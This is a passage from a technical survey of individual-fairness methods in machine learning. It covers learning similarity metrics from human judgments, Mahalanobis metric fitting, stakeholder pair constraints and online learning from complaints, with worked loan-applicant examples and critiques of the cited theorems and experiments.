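The method needs no formula for the metric and assumes nothing about its structure. An arbiter states the distances for a random sample of pairs, and the answers may be noisy as long as they are right on average. Estimating the average over a set requires enough sampled pairs to fall into it, so each set must contain a minimum share of all pairs. The minimum matters for small groups. If a group is 2.5% of the population and its members resemble a fifth of everyone else, the pairs linking the group to the people it resembles are about 1% of all pairs, so a sample of 10,000 distances would include about 100 of them.

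Kim and colleagues suggest that whoever commissions the distances can choose which pairs to sample more often. A regulator that wants to protect a particular small group can therefore oversample that group.

The collection must be rich to give much protection. Suppose it contains only the set of all pairs between two racial groups, P and Q, and that P has better credit on average. The average distance between the groups is then large, so the bank may give them very different average scores. It could use this freedom to prefer unqualified members of P to qualified members of Q. The bank loses that freedom if the collection also includes the set of pairs between qualified members of P and qualified members of Q.

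Kim and colleagues therefore propose collections that contain every set a simple computation can pick out, such as a short decision tree or a combination of a few features. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are 19,800 ways to describe a group by the values of two features, and about 392 million ways to pair one such group with another. The number of sampled distances grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so squaring the number of sets would only double the main term in the sample size. If each protected set contains at least 1% of pairs and τ is 0.05, the formula still gives hundreds of thousands of distances, before constant factors, and each is a real-valued query, the kind that Ilvento tries hardest to avoid.

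To train the classifier, the algorithm repeatedly looks for a set whose constraint the current scores violate. If it finds one, it adjusts the scores to reduce the violation. Otherwise it adjusts them to reduce the bank's loss. Searching hundreds of millions of sets at each step is slow, but a good learning algorithm for the collection can speed up the search. If one-way functions exist, no efficient method works for every collection without an assumption like the existence of such a learning algorithm. A bank can also apply the procedure to a finished model's scores without retraining the model, but the guarantee then covers only the people whose scores it adjusted.

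A guarantee about averages can imply one about individual pairs. Suppose the average distance in a set is 0.02 and τ is 0.03. The average gap in scores is then at most 0.05, so at least three quarters of the pairs have a gap of no more than 0.20. This requires only that the set belong to the collection, even if nobody knows beforehand that the people in it are similar. In a set that mixes close and distant pairs, the guarantee can hold even when close pairs get very different scores. If half the pairs are 0.05 apart and half are 0.55 apart, the average distance is 0.30, so a bank could give the close pairs gaps of 0.60 and the distant pairs none.

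Kim and colleagues prove that a limited sample is not enough to protect every large set instead of a chosen collection. The number of random distances must grow at least with the logarithm of the number of sets, or the classifier will be almost useless. Rothblum and Yona do protect all large groups, but they need to know the metric.

### Comparison sets and the hostile vendor

A hostile vendor can do little with scattered errors in the metric, because the accurate distances around them still limit how far apart the scores can be. But if the distances are wrong for every pair that links one group to similar people outside it, nothing keeps the group's scores close to theirs. Ilvento expects that deciding which errors matter will resemble deciding which comparison sets to protect, but does not develop the idea.

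The connection takes only one step. Suppose that for every set S in a collection, the average learned distance is no more than τ above the average true distance. If a classifier obeys the learned distance, then

average of |p(u) − p(v)| ≤ average of D′(u, v) ≤ average of D(u, v) + τ

over each set, so it satisfies the guarantee of Kim and colleagues. A designer can check the second inequality by asking the arbiter about a sample of pairs, whatever method produced D′.

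Suppose the vendor refuses everyone in the group that makes up 2.5% of the population and gives similar outsiders a 60% chance. If the true distance between the group and these outsiders averages 0.10, the learned distances must average at least 0.60 for the classifier to obey them. A test on the 100 or so sampled pairs that link the group to similar outsiders would easily expose this error of at least 0.50. The 59-pair test of the whole population would probably include no such pair, or one at most. But the comparison test works only if the collection contains the set these pairs are sampled from, and a vendor who knows the collection can look for a group outside it.

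### When learning fails

Sometimes the arbiters agree with one another but the learned distance is still wrong about new people. Ilvento regards this failure as useful information. It may mean that the designer should try another learning method. It may also mean that the judgments depend on things the data do not record, as with the applicant's missing year, or that similarity for this task is so complex that fair decisions will always need human oversight.

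Ilvento would not assume that the latter cases should be automated, writing that replacing human judgment in sensitive settings "should be viewed as a privilege and not a right". For example, if a college's admissions officers agree about which applicants are alike, but its classifiers cannot reproduce their judgments for next year's applicants, the college has a reason to let the officers keep deciding.

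## Fitting a parametric metric to noisy answers

Ilvento's method needs a separate classifier for every representative and threshold because it assumes almost nothing about how the arbiter compares people. Most of the method also treats every answer as correct. A designer who assumes a formula for the distance has much less to learn. The formula contains a fixed set of unknown numbers, called parameters, and the designer looks for the values that best explain all the answers together, even if some are wrong.

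### The Mahalanobis distance

The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance. If each person's file is a list x of p numbers, the distance between two people is

D_K(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ K (x − x′)),

where K is a p × p matrix of weights. The expression under the root multiplies every pair of feature differences together, weights each product by an entry of K, and adds up the results. K must be positive semidefinite, which means that this sum is never negative.

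The diagonal entries of K weight single features, and the off-diagonal entries weight pairs of features. Suppose the features are income and debt in units of $10,000, and K has 0.01 on the diagonal and −0.01 elsewhere. The distance between two people is then 0.1 times the absolute difference between their values of income minus debt. Someone who earns $50,000 and owes $20,000 is at distance zero from someone who earns $60,000 and owes $30,000, and at distance 0.1 from someone who earns $60,000 and owes $20,000. This K has rank 1 because the distance depends on only one combination of the features. If K has rank r, it can be written as AAᵀ for some p × r matrix A, and the distance is the ordinary straight-line distance after Aᵀ reduces each file to r numbers.

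With 20 features, K has 210 distinct entries regardless of the group's size, and only 57 of them can vary freely if K has rank 3. The formula also satisfies the triangle inequality and gives a distance for anyone whose features are known, including next year's applicants.

In exchange, the designer accepts that a given difference counts equally everywhere. A $10,000 gap in income adds as much distance between two rich applicants as between two poor ones. The weight of a missed payment can't depend on whether the applicant was ill at the time. Mahalanobis distances also have no upper limit, so a bank that uses total variation has to cap them at 1.

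Transforming the features first can help, for instance by replacing income with its logarithm. *Metric Learning in an RKHS* (2025) extends the theory of learning from triplets to a broad family of such non-linear transformations. But if the arbiter's distance doesn't fit the chosen formula, more answers will only bring the designer closer to the formula's best approximation, which may greatly overstate the distance between some pairs.

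### Learning from people who should count as alike

Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) fitted such distances to two kinds of absolute judgment in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*. They often use the internal values of a neural network as features, and they usually omit the square root.

FACE, a method by Mukherjee and colleagues, starts from groups whose members should all count as alike. Any difference within a group is presumably irrelevant, so FACE finds the directions in which members differ most and gives them a weight of zero, and all other directions a weight of one. For example, a program that screens CVs should treat all first names alike, so the researchers took numerical representations of 1,200 popular baby names from New York City and removed the 3, 10 or 50 directions in which the names varied most.

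The error in the resulting matrix has a bound with two parts. One part shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows. The other is

1 / (ratio − 1),

where the ratio compares the weakest irrelevant variation within groups with the strongest variation of any other kind. More data does not reduce this part. If the ratio is 11, it stays at 0.1. If the ratio is 2, it is 1, which is the largest error a matrix of this kind can have, so the theorem guarantees nothing. FACE therefore needs groups whose members really do differ only in irrelevant ways.

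EXPLORE, their other method, uses pairs that a judge has labelled comparable or not comparable. It assumes that the judge calls a pair comparable with probability

2 / (1 + exp(s)),

where s is the squared distance. Identical people are always comparable, and the probability falls towards zero as they move apart. EXPLORE looks for the K that makes the observed labels most likely. This problem has no false peaks, and the error in K shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the formula is right and the features are bounded. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend FACE for clean groups and EXPLORE for noisy judgments.

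The researchers did not collect judgments for their experiments with EXPLORE and FACE. For EXPLORE, they labelled 50,000 pairs of names as comparable and 50,000 pairs of a positive and a negative word as not comparable. EXPLORE and FACE (with 50 directions) each removed five of seven unwanted associations between words, such as the one between European-American names and pleasant words.

They also applied EXPLORE to the Adult dataset, which contains records of 48,842 people and whether each earned more than $50,000. They called two people comparable if they were of opposite gender and in the same income group. A classifier trained with the learned metric gave the same prediction after a change in marital status 96.6% of the time, compared with 84.8% for an ordinary classifier and 93.4% for one trained with a hand-built metric. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to high and low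 earners, was 79.4%, compared with 82.9% for the ordinary classifier.

These labels are a poor substitute for an arbiter because they come from the outcome that the classifier predicts. If an employer underpays a woman, the labels mark her as incomparable to an equally qualified man who earns more than $50,000, and the metric learns to separate them.

### Predicting triplet answers

*Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics* (Jain, Mason and Nowak, 2017) studies what can be learned about K from triplet answers. They assume only that each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. They choose the K with the smallest average loss on the answers, subject to a limit on the sum of its eigenvalues, which favours low rank.

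They bound the excess risk, which is how much worse the fitted K predicts new answers than the best available K does. If the features have no preferred direction, the excess risk after m random answers is of order

√(rp(log p + log² n) / m)

for n people, p features and rank r. The number of answers must therefore grow roughly in proportion to rp, which is 60 for 20 features and rank 3. They also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case, even if only a few features matter. In their simulations with 200 people, the number of answers needed grew in proportion to both p and r, as the theory predicts.

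The constants, however, are large. For 20 features and rank 3, the explicit version of the theorem requires about 40 million answers to reduce the excess risk to 0.1, compared with a loss of 0.69 for guessing.

The order of the distances alone does not determine their scale, so Jain, Mason and Nowak need a known link function to recover K itself. This function converts a difference in squared distances into the probability of an answer.

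### The method of Olson and colleagues

Olson and colleagues assume a particular link function, the Bradley-Terry model (1952), in which every item has a strength and the odds that one item beats another are the ratio of their strengths. Here, one person beats another by being judged further from person i, and person j's strength is exp(s(i, j)), where s is again the squared distance. This gives the same formula as Jain, Jamieson and Nowak's main example of ordinal embedding, so the size of a majority depends only on the difference between the two squared distances. An answer that disagrees with a metric is evidence against it but doesn't rule it out.

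The loss is the average, over all the answers, of

−log(probability that the metric gives to the answer received).

An answer with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and an answer with probability 0.1 adds 2.30. The metric with the lowest loss makes the observed answers most likely.

The loss is convex in K, so a minimum would be easy to find if K were unrestricted. But Olson and colleagues optimise over A, with K = AAᵀ, which guarantees that K is positive semidefinite and has the right rank. This makes the loss non-convex in A. The matrices A and −A give the same K and therefore the same loss. If the loss were convex in A, then whenever A and −A were minima, the zero matrix halfway between them would be one too, even though it puts everyone at distance zero. The gradient is also zero at the zero matrix, so gradient descent that started there would never leave it.

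The algorithm therefore needs a good starting point, which it gets from an existing method called Rank Centrality. For each person i, Rank Centrality sets up a random walk among the other people. The walk tends to move from j to k if the judges said that k is further from i, so in the long run it spends the most time at the people furthest from i. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the long-run share of time it spends at j is proportional to exp(s(i, j)). The logarithm of this share is therefore s(i, j) plus a constant that does not depend on j.

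Doing this for every i produces a table of squared distances with one unknown constant per row. The algorithm subtracts the row and column averages, which removes the constants and turns the distances into information about people's relative positions. It then solves an eigenvector problem to find the r combinations of features that best reproduce those positions. Methods based on eigenvectors are called spectral, so this procedure is called spectral initialisation. Before these steps, the algorithm sets aside the 10% of people with the largest feature vectors, because very large distances make the random walk unreliable.

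From this starting point, ordinary gradient descent repeatedly changes A by a small amount in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Close to the true matrix, the loss curves upward in every direction that matters, so each step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error until the error levels off at order 1/n.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem states that after T steps on data about n people,

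‖K̂ − K*‖ ≤ constant × (e^(−T) + 1/n),

where K̂ is the learned matrix and K* the true one. The norm on the left is the largest error in a squared distance per unit of squared difference between two people's features.

The theorem assumes that the true distance is a Mahalanobis distance of low rank and that the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model. People must be independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails, and the distances between them must not all be nearly equal. Each possible triplet has the same fixed chance of being asked about, so the number of answers grows with the cube of n, the number of people. Halving the 1/n term takes twice as many people and eight times as many answers.

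The theorem assumes a fixed number of features, although Olson and colleagues say the number can grow for gradient descent if p⁴/n tends to zero. In their synthetic experiments, with 20 features and 120 people, p⁴/n is about 1,300, so the theorem does little to explain why those experiments worked.

The term e^(−T) is optimistic. The proof shows only that the starting error is multiplied by some unspecified factor ρ below 1 at each step. If ρ were 0.99, 13% of the starting error would remain after 200 steps.

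The proof also has a gap. Gradient descent must start within a distance of order 1/√(n log n) of the true matrix, but the argument for the initialisation establishes only entry errors of order √(log n / n), which is larger by a factor of log n. The proof then uses the smaller bound. A sharper argument might close the gap, since the answers about different people are independent.

### What the experiments tested

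Olson and colleagues simulated all the human answers in their experiments. For each dataset, they generated a random true matrix of rank 3 and drew the answers from the Bradley-Terry model. The metric was invented even for the datasets about real people, which cover subjects including employment, credit card default and diabetes. Since the algorithm fits the same formula that produced the answers, the experiments could not show how well it works when judges make other kinds of mistakes.

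The simulations also used a very large number of answers. Olson and colleagues included each triplet with probability one half, counting "j or k?" and "k or j?" separately, which gives about 840,000 answers for the 120 people in each synthetic dataset. At 25 answers a minute, the speed of Tamuz and colleagues' participants, real judges would need about 560 hours. The 120 people form only 7,140 pairs, so asking judges for every distance directly would take less than a hundredth as many answers. The appendix varies the distribution of the features but not the sampling rate, so it doesn't show how well the method works with a number of answers that a bank could realistically collect.

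In every setting, gradient descent came close to the true matrix within 200 steps. Olson and colleagues then trained a neural network to be fair under the learned metric and measured its fairness under both metrics.

Olson and colleagues trained the classifier with SenSeI (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020), which adds a penalty for unfairness to the ordinary loss. The penalty is ρ times the largest average change in output that can result from replacing each person with someone else, where the average distance between the original people and their replacements is at most ε. Here ρ is a weight, unrelated to the convergence rate. They set ρ to 5 and ε to 0.1.

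SenSeI limits the average change in output at a single distance scale, set by ε, rather than enforcing the Lipschitz condition for every pair. If the largest average change is 0.02, for instance, up to 20% of people may still have someone within ε whose output differs from theirs by 0.10 or more.

The main fairness measure, ζ, comes from *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (Maity, Xue and colleagues, 2021). For each person, an algorithm searches for a similar point in feature space where the classifier performs worse. ζ is the average ratio of the loss at the new point to the loss at the original. Maity and colleagues suggest tolerating a ratio of up to 1.25, by analogy with the four-fifths rule in US employment law, under which no group's selection rate should be less than 80% of the highest group's.

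The appendix also reports the largest ratio of treatment distance to fairness distance across all pairs, which is the smallest Lipschitz factor the classifier satisfies. The table shows both measures for seven of the fourteen settings.

| Data | ζ, learned metric | ζ, true metric | Worst pair, learned metric | Worst pair, true metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, unequal variances | 1.0066 | 1.0032 | 19.99 | 14.24 |
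| Synthetic, strongly correlated | 1.0022 | 0.9962 | 24.59 | 21.78 |
| Synthetic, weakly correlated | 0.9986 | 1.0017 | 13.62 | 26.14 |
| Employment | 0.9999 | 0.9980 | 7.38 | 6.45 |
| Credit card default | 0.9982 | 1.0028 | 2.47 | 0.95 |
| Diabetes | 1.0009 | 0.9995 | 2.42 | 2.52 |
| Community crime | 1.1096 | 1.1829 | 6.20 | 5.89 |

The two values of ζ differ by 0.14% to 0.60% in the five settings reported in the main text. The largest difference in the appendix is 6.2%, for the community crime data.

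Small differences in ζ are weak evidence that the learned metric works. ζ should be at least 1, because the search looks for points where the classifier does worse. But five of the ten values in the main text are below 1, so in those cases the search found points where the classifier did no worse on average. Maity and colleagues warn that their test can detect only the violations that its search finds.

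A classifier whose output barely varies would also have a ζ close to 1 under any metric. Olson and colleagues don't report accuracy, so readers cannot rule this out. Fairness training can reduce accuracy; on the Adult data, with ρ at 40, SenSeI lowered balanced accuracy from 82.9% to 76.8%. A useful control would be to train a classifier with a deliberately wrong metric and measure its ζ under the true one. If that ζ were also close to 1, the experiment would not show that learning the metric had helped. Neither the main text nor the appendix includes such a control.

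The worst-pair ratios differ much more, by 1.25% to 160%. Olson and colleagues consider this measure unstable because it depends on a single pair, and a small error in a very short distance can change it greatly. But the Lipschitz condition applies to every pair and is strictest for very similar people. With the weakly correlated data, a bank could set the Lipschitz factor at 13.62 and every pair would pass under the learned metric, even though at least one pair would exceed its limit under the true metric by 92%.

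Averages should be more stable than the worst pair. *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness* (2020) proves that a small error in the metric can change a related audit statistic, based on average loss, by only a limited amount, but there is no such result for the worst pair.

### From a matrix error to a submetric

A learned matrix can be close to the true one and still overestimate distances. Suppose the matrix error ‖K̂ − K*‖ is at most η. By the definition of the norm, for any two people,

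|D̂(x, x′)² − D(x, x′)²| ≤ η‖x − x′‖²,

where D̂ is the learned distance and ‖x − x′‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between their features. Mukherjee and colleagues use this inequality to bound a classifier's average loss. It limits the error in both directions, so it allows D̂ to be too large.

The error is in the squared distance, so it affects the distance most for people the arbiter considers similar. With 20 features, each scaled to have variance 1, the average of ‖x − x′‖² is 40. If η is 0.001, the squared distance for an average pair can be wrong by 0.04. If the arbiter considers such a pair identical, their learned distance could be √0.04 = 0.20 instead of 0.

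The inequality also provides a repair. Rearranging it gives D² ≥ D̂² − η‖x − x′‖², so the distance

D′(x, x′) = √max{0, D̂(x, x′)² − η‖x − x′‖²}

never exceeds the true one. It is a submetric, and its guarantee extends to people nobody has judged, with no share of unprotected pairs, as long as the true distance has the Mahalanobis form. Ilvento's guarantee for new people is weaker because it assumes less.

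For the three loan applicants, suppose each pair's features differ by the average amount and η is 0.001.

| Pair | True distance | Largest possible learned distance | Repaired distance if the learned one is exact | Smallest possible repaired distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| A and C | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The repair forces the bank to give A and B the same chance of a loan. It is especially harmful when many features are irrelevant. If the true matrix has rank 3 and there are 20 features, 17 directions have no effect on the true distance, but differences in those directions still increase the amount subtracted. Two applicants who differ in relevant ways could therefore end up with a learned distance of zero because they also differ in many irrelevant ways.

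The bank also needs a value for η, but the theorems for EXPLORE and for Olson and colleagues' method have unspecified constants. Jain, Mason and Nowak give explicit constants for recovering K. But for 20 features, rank 3, 120 people and squared distances that differ by at most 5 within a triplet, their bound requires more than 10^17 answers to guarantee that K is within 10% of the truth.

A bank would instead have to estimate the error by asking the arbiter for numerical distances on some random pairs. As with Ilvento's method, this test can show that large overestimates are rare but can't rule them out.

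### Scale taken from the judges' mistakes

Even a perfect estimate of K* may have the wrong scale for a fairness metric, because the Bradley-Terry model takes its scale from the judges' mistakes. If a share q of judges say that A is closer to B than to C, then

s(A, C) − s(A, B) = log(q / (1 − q)).

The squares of the arbiter's distances, 0.10 and 0.35, differ by 0.1125, so the model predicts that only 53% of judges will say A is closer to B. If all distances lie between 0 and 1, their squares can differ by at most 1, and the model can't predict a majority above 73%. To fit a panel that agrees more often than this, the learned metric must assign some distances above 1.

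Suppose several panels have the same view of the applicants' relative distances but answer with different degrees of consistency. The model gives each panel a different metric:

| Judges who say A is closer to B than to C | A and B | B and C | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 1.33 | 1.55 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 1.92 | 2.24 |

More consistent judges leave the bank freer to treat people differently. With the 90% panel, the bank may give A a 70% chance of a loan and B a 26% chance, and the distances to C impose no constraint. Training the judges better, or giving them more time with each file, would weaken the applicants' protection even if nobody changed their view of who is similar. A vendor who wanted looser limits could choose judges who make few mistakes.

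If judges never err, no finite metric minimises the loss. The theoretical guarantees weaken even before judges become error-free, because the error bound for Rank Centrality depends on a quantity that can grow exponentially with the size of K*.

EXPLORE has a similar problem. Under its formula, a pair has a one-half chance of being called comparable when the squared distance is log 3, or about 1.10. A pair that divides the judges equally is therefore more than 1 apart. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so a constraint based on it places no limit on how differently the bank may treat them. FACE takes its scale from the features, so measuring every feature in units half as large would double the distances, or quadruple them if the square root is omitted.

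Many uses of metric learning don't depend on the scale of the distances. Finding the most similar image, for example, requires only their order, and *Sample complexity of learning Mahalanobis distance metrics* (2015) fixes the largest singular value of the matrix at 1. In SenSeI the scale matters because ε is in the units of the metric. If the distances quadruple and ε stays at 0.1, the penalty covers only people who were within 0.025 of each other on the old scale.

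A bank can reset the scale with a numerical judgment. If the arbiter puts A and B at 0.10 and the learned distance is 0.44, multiplying every learned distance by 0.10/0.44 restores the arbiter's values for all three pairs. This works because the panel's relative distances are exactly right. If they are only approximately right, a factor based on a single pair may be too large for other pairs. The bank could ask about several pairs and use the smallest factor, which guards against overestimates but makes most distances too small. Either way, the bank needs answers to the real-valued queries that Olson and colleagues designed their method to avoid.

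## Constraints on pairs without a metric

A bank can avoid the problem of scale by training its classifier to match people's judgments directly, without computing a distance. It can ask them which applicants deserve the same treatment, or which of its decisions are unfair. A judgment about two particular people used in training this way is called a pair constraint.

### Four possible answers

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) show a stakeholder two people and offer four answers: the two should be treated the same, the first should be treated at least as well as the second, the second should be treated at least as well as the first, or there is no constraint. The classifier learns from repayment data who should get a loan, and the stakeholder is never asked to decide that.

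With the two one-sided answers, stakeholders can say whose chance should be at least as high, which a distance cannot express.

Stakeholders may contradict themselves or one another. Suppose their answers require that B do at least as well as A, C at least as well as B, and A at least as well as C. The bank can satisfy all three requirements only by giving A, B and C the same chance. Giving everyone the same chance satisfies any set of answers, but contradictions make the bank's decisions less accurate.

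Jung and colleagues therefore allow two kinds of slack. Let w_ij be the share of stakeholders who want person j to do at least as well as person i, and let m be the number of ordered pairs they were shown. The task is to minimise the classifier's error subject to

p(i) − p(j) ≤ γ + e_ij for every ordered pair, and

(1/m) Σ w_ij e_ij ≤ η.

The first slack, γ, is the largest gap in scores that doesn't count as a violation. The second, η, limits the average excess e_ij beyond that gap, weighted by the share of stakeholders who want each constraint. Suppose γ is 0.05, m is 10, and 60% of stakeholders want C to do at least as well as A. If A scores 0.70 and C scores 0.40, the gap exceeds γ by 0.25, which adds 0.6 × 0.25/10 = 0.015 to the average. If η is 0.01, the bank has to narrow the gap to about 0.22, even if it satisfies every other constraint. If η is zero, the weights have no effect, and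 a constraint that 1% of stakeholders want is as strict as one that all of them want.

### A game between a learner and an auditor

Jung and colleagues solve this problem by simulating a repeated game between a learner and an auditor, here a piece of software. The auditor keeps a weight for each constraint and one for the overall budget η. In each round it raises the weights of the constraints that the previous classifiers violated. The learner then trains a new classifier to minimise its errors plus the weighted violations. If A's score has been too high relative to C's, the penalty for approving A rises and the penalty for approving C falls. The learner's task is therefore ordinary classification with a different penalty for each mistake, which standard software can handle. Averaging the yes-or-no classifiers from all the rounds gives each person a probability of approval.

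The first theorem says that

((2C_λ √(log n) + C_τ) / ν)²

rounds are enough for n people. The resulting error is within 2ν of the best possible, no pair exceeds its limit by more than (1 + 2ν)/C_λ, and the average exceeds η by at most (1 + 2ν)/C_τ. The constants C_λ and C_τ cap the auditor's weights. For 1,000 people, an error within 10 percentage points of the best and violations within 0.05 of their limits would take about 7.6 million rounds, each of which trains a classifier. In the experiments, 1,000 rounds were enough.

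The second theorem concerns people outside the sample. Standard learning theory covers the classifier's error, because the constraints only narrow the choice of classifiers. Fairness is harder to guarantee because the judged pairs overlap and there are infinitely many ways to mix classifiers. Jung and colleagues approximate every mixture by an average of a limited number of classifiers, then show that the average violation on judged pairs is close to the average in the population. The constants are again so large that, for linear rules on nine features, keeping the two averages within 0.10 of each other takes about 6.5 billion people and 175 million judged pairs. The guarantee also covers only an average over random pairs.

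### What 43 students wanted

Jung and colleagues tried the method on records of 5,829 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had gathered the records to examine COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Police rearrested 46% of these defendants within two years.

Each of 43 undergraduates saw 50 random pairs of defendants, with their age, sex, race, criminal history and current charge, but not whether police rearrested them. The students said only whether the classifier should treat the two people equally, rather than choosing among all four answers. They received no guidance about what fairness means.

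The researchers then trained a linear classifier under each student's constraints, with η at zero and a range of values for γ. Without constraints, the lowest error was 32%. Some students' constraints allowed large reductions in unfairness with a slight increase in error, while others raised the error to about 50%. Predicting that nobody will reoffend would satisfy every constraint with an error of 46%, so in the hardest cases the algorithm probably did not find the best classifier.

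With γ at 0.3, students who set more constraints tended to get classifiers with higher error (a correlation of 0.69), but the error still varied by nearly 8 percentage points among students who set about 16. The error was less correlated (0.49) with the number of constraints that pair a defendant who reoffended with one who did not. This is surprising, because one might expect these to be the constraints that raise the error.

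Together the students set 1,432 constraints, covering two-thirds of the pairs they saw. The most accurate classifier already satisfied about three-quarters of these constraints, whereas a classifier that predicted rearrest for 46% of defendants would give the same prediction to only about half of all random pairs. The students' judgments of who is alike therefore agreed considerably with the most accurate classifier's predictions.

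The study shows that the algorithm can run on real judgments and that people differ widely in what they ask for. The researchers measured fairness only on the pairs that the students had judged, so the study does not show that the protection extends to other pairs. The students were not stakeholders, and Jung and colleagues offer the study as a template for work with people whom the decisions affect, such as inmates.

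### Learning from complaints

Judges can also react to decisions a system has already made. Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, imagine a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but can't state a metric. In each round, k people apply and a bank gives each a probability of being chosen. The regulator then names every pair whose probabilities differ too much under a hidden standard, which is a Mahalanobis distance on p features.

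The bank starts with a guess at each distance and chooses the most profitable probabilities that its guesses allow. The guess for a pair was too high if the regulator objects, and not too high if the regulator accepts a gap in probability as wide as the guess permits. If the regulator accepts a narrower gap, the guess could still be too high, so the bank ignores that pair for the round. The squared distance is linear in the entries of the weight matrix, so the bank can improve its guesses with an existing method for learning linear functions from this kind of feedback. Because the regulator reacts to the gaps in probability, the learned distances are also on the right scale.

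Gillen and colleagues prove that the number of violations larger than ε is at most of order

k²p² log(p/ε),

however long the bank operates. The bank's regret, meaning the reward it loses compared with the best policy that obeys the true metric, is of order k²p² log T + p√T after T rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. With ten applicants a round, 20 features and ε at 0.05, the limit on violations is about 240,000 before constant factors. Ten applicants form 45 pairs, so a bank with one round a day could treat every pair unfairly for 14 years without exceeding it.

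The constraint covers only applicants in the same round. If A applies on Monday and B on Tuesday, giving A a better chance doesn't violate it. Gillen and colleagues chose this partly so that the bank could improve over time without being bound by its early mistakes.

### A judge without a metric

*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2020) drops most of these assumptions. The judge needs to report only one unfairly treated pair per round, if there is one. The judge's distances can violate the triangle inequality and even change from round to round.

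The method turns each complaint into training data. If the judge says that A's chance of approval is too high compared with B's, the bank adds C copies of A marked "refuse" and C copies of B marked "approve", then runs an ordinary learning algorithm. C must be at least (k + 1)/ε, where k is the number of applicants and ε is the slack that the judge tolerates minus the smaller slack allowed to the fair classifiers used for comparison. With ten applicants and ε at 0.05, one complaint adds at least 440 artificial records to the ten real ones.

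For a set of |H| possible classifiers, a simple version of the method keeps both the regret and the number of rounds with a violation below

(C + k) √(T log |H|).

Both therefore shrink as a share of the rounds. But with a million classifiers, the limit on unfair rounds is higher than the total number of rounds until the bank has completed about 730,000.

The limit on violations also depends on an assumption that Bechavod and colleagues added in a 2022 revision, which reported an error in the original proof. The algorithm minimises a combined loss, so unusually high accuracy in fair rounds can offset the penalty for unfairness in others. To rule this out, they assume that in rounds without a violation the bank's classifiers are no more accurate in total than the best classifier that is fair in every round. They expect this to hold approximately when accurate prediction doesn't conflict with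 the judge's standard, or when each round's applicants resemble the previous round's. The bound on regret does not need the assumption.

If applicants are random draws from a population, the average of all the bank's classifiers also satisfies approximate metric fairness. Its slack and its share of unprotected pairs both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds. Averaging can cause unfairness, because the classifiers may be unfair to different pairs. If each of 10,000 classifiers treats 1% of pairs unfairly, the proof guarantees only that their average is unfair to at most 10% of pairs, even after allowing an extra slack of 0.10.

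### Panels of judges

Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, replace the single judge with a panel. A pair counts as unfairly treated if enough of the panel members object, and the threshold can be set anywhere from one member to all of them. They also account for one-sided feedback, as when a bank learns whether someone repays only if it approves the loan.

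Bechavod (2024), in *Monotone Individual Fairness*, extends this to any voting rule under which an extra objection never cancels a violation. For each pair, the panel's verdict under such a rule always matches that of one particular member. If three judges would accept gaps of up to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, a majority objects once the gap exceeds 0.10, so the majority verdict matches the middle judge's.

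Different members may decide for different pairs, and the panel's combined standard can then break the triangle inequality even if every member's standard satisfies it:

| | A and B | B and C | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Second judge | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Third judge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The majority would accept a gap of 0.40 between A and C, but its other two verdicts require all three scores to be equal. A method that assumes a metric cannot represent this panel's verdicts, while one that works from complaints can follow them.

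Bechavod's algorithm has regret of order √T and violations of order T^(3/4). If the bank sees outcomes only for people it approves, these rise to T^(2/3) and T^(5/6). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that allows about 32,000 violations in the first case and 100,000 in the second. The 2020 bound on violations grows more slowly, but it depends on the added assumption. Bechavod's algorithm needs far less computation than earlier algorithms, which trained T classifiers in every round. The number of classifiers it trains in each round depends mainly on the judges' tolerance.

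### Threshold rules and Lipschitz rules

When a stakeholder asks for two people to be treated equally, their scores may differ by at most a fixed tolerance γ, such as 0.05. This is a threshold rule, which classifies each pair as similar or not and applies the same tolerance to all similar pairs. The Lipschitz condition instead gives every pair its own limit.

Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, explains how the Lipschitz condition and threshold rules are related. Suppose people count as similar when their fairness distance is at most r. Under the Lipschitz condition, their scores differ by at most r, so the classifier satisfies any threshold rule with a tolerance of r or more. The converse fails because a threshold rule with a positive tolerance lets even identical people get different scores. If the tolerance is smaller than r, neither rule implies the other.

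The table shows the limits for the three loan applicants when r is 0.30.

| Pair | Lipschitz limit | Threshold limit, tolerance 0.30 | Threshold limit, tolerance 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| B and C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| A and C | 0.35 | 0.60, through B | 0.16, through B |

A and C are too far apart to count as similar, but each is similar to B, so the scores of A and C can differ by at most twice the tolerance. Shah shows that these chains determine how much the scores must change. A pair's excess is the gap between its scores minus the total tolerance along the shortest chain between the two people (or minus 1, if that is smaller), and at least one score must move by at least half the largest excess. With a tolerance of 0.08 and original scores of 0.70, 0.62 and 0.40, the largest excess is 0.14, reached by both B and C and A and C, so at least one score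 must move by at least 0.07. Lowering A and B by 0.07 and raising C by 0.07 gives 0.63, 0.55 and 0.47, which satisfies every limit.

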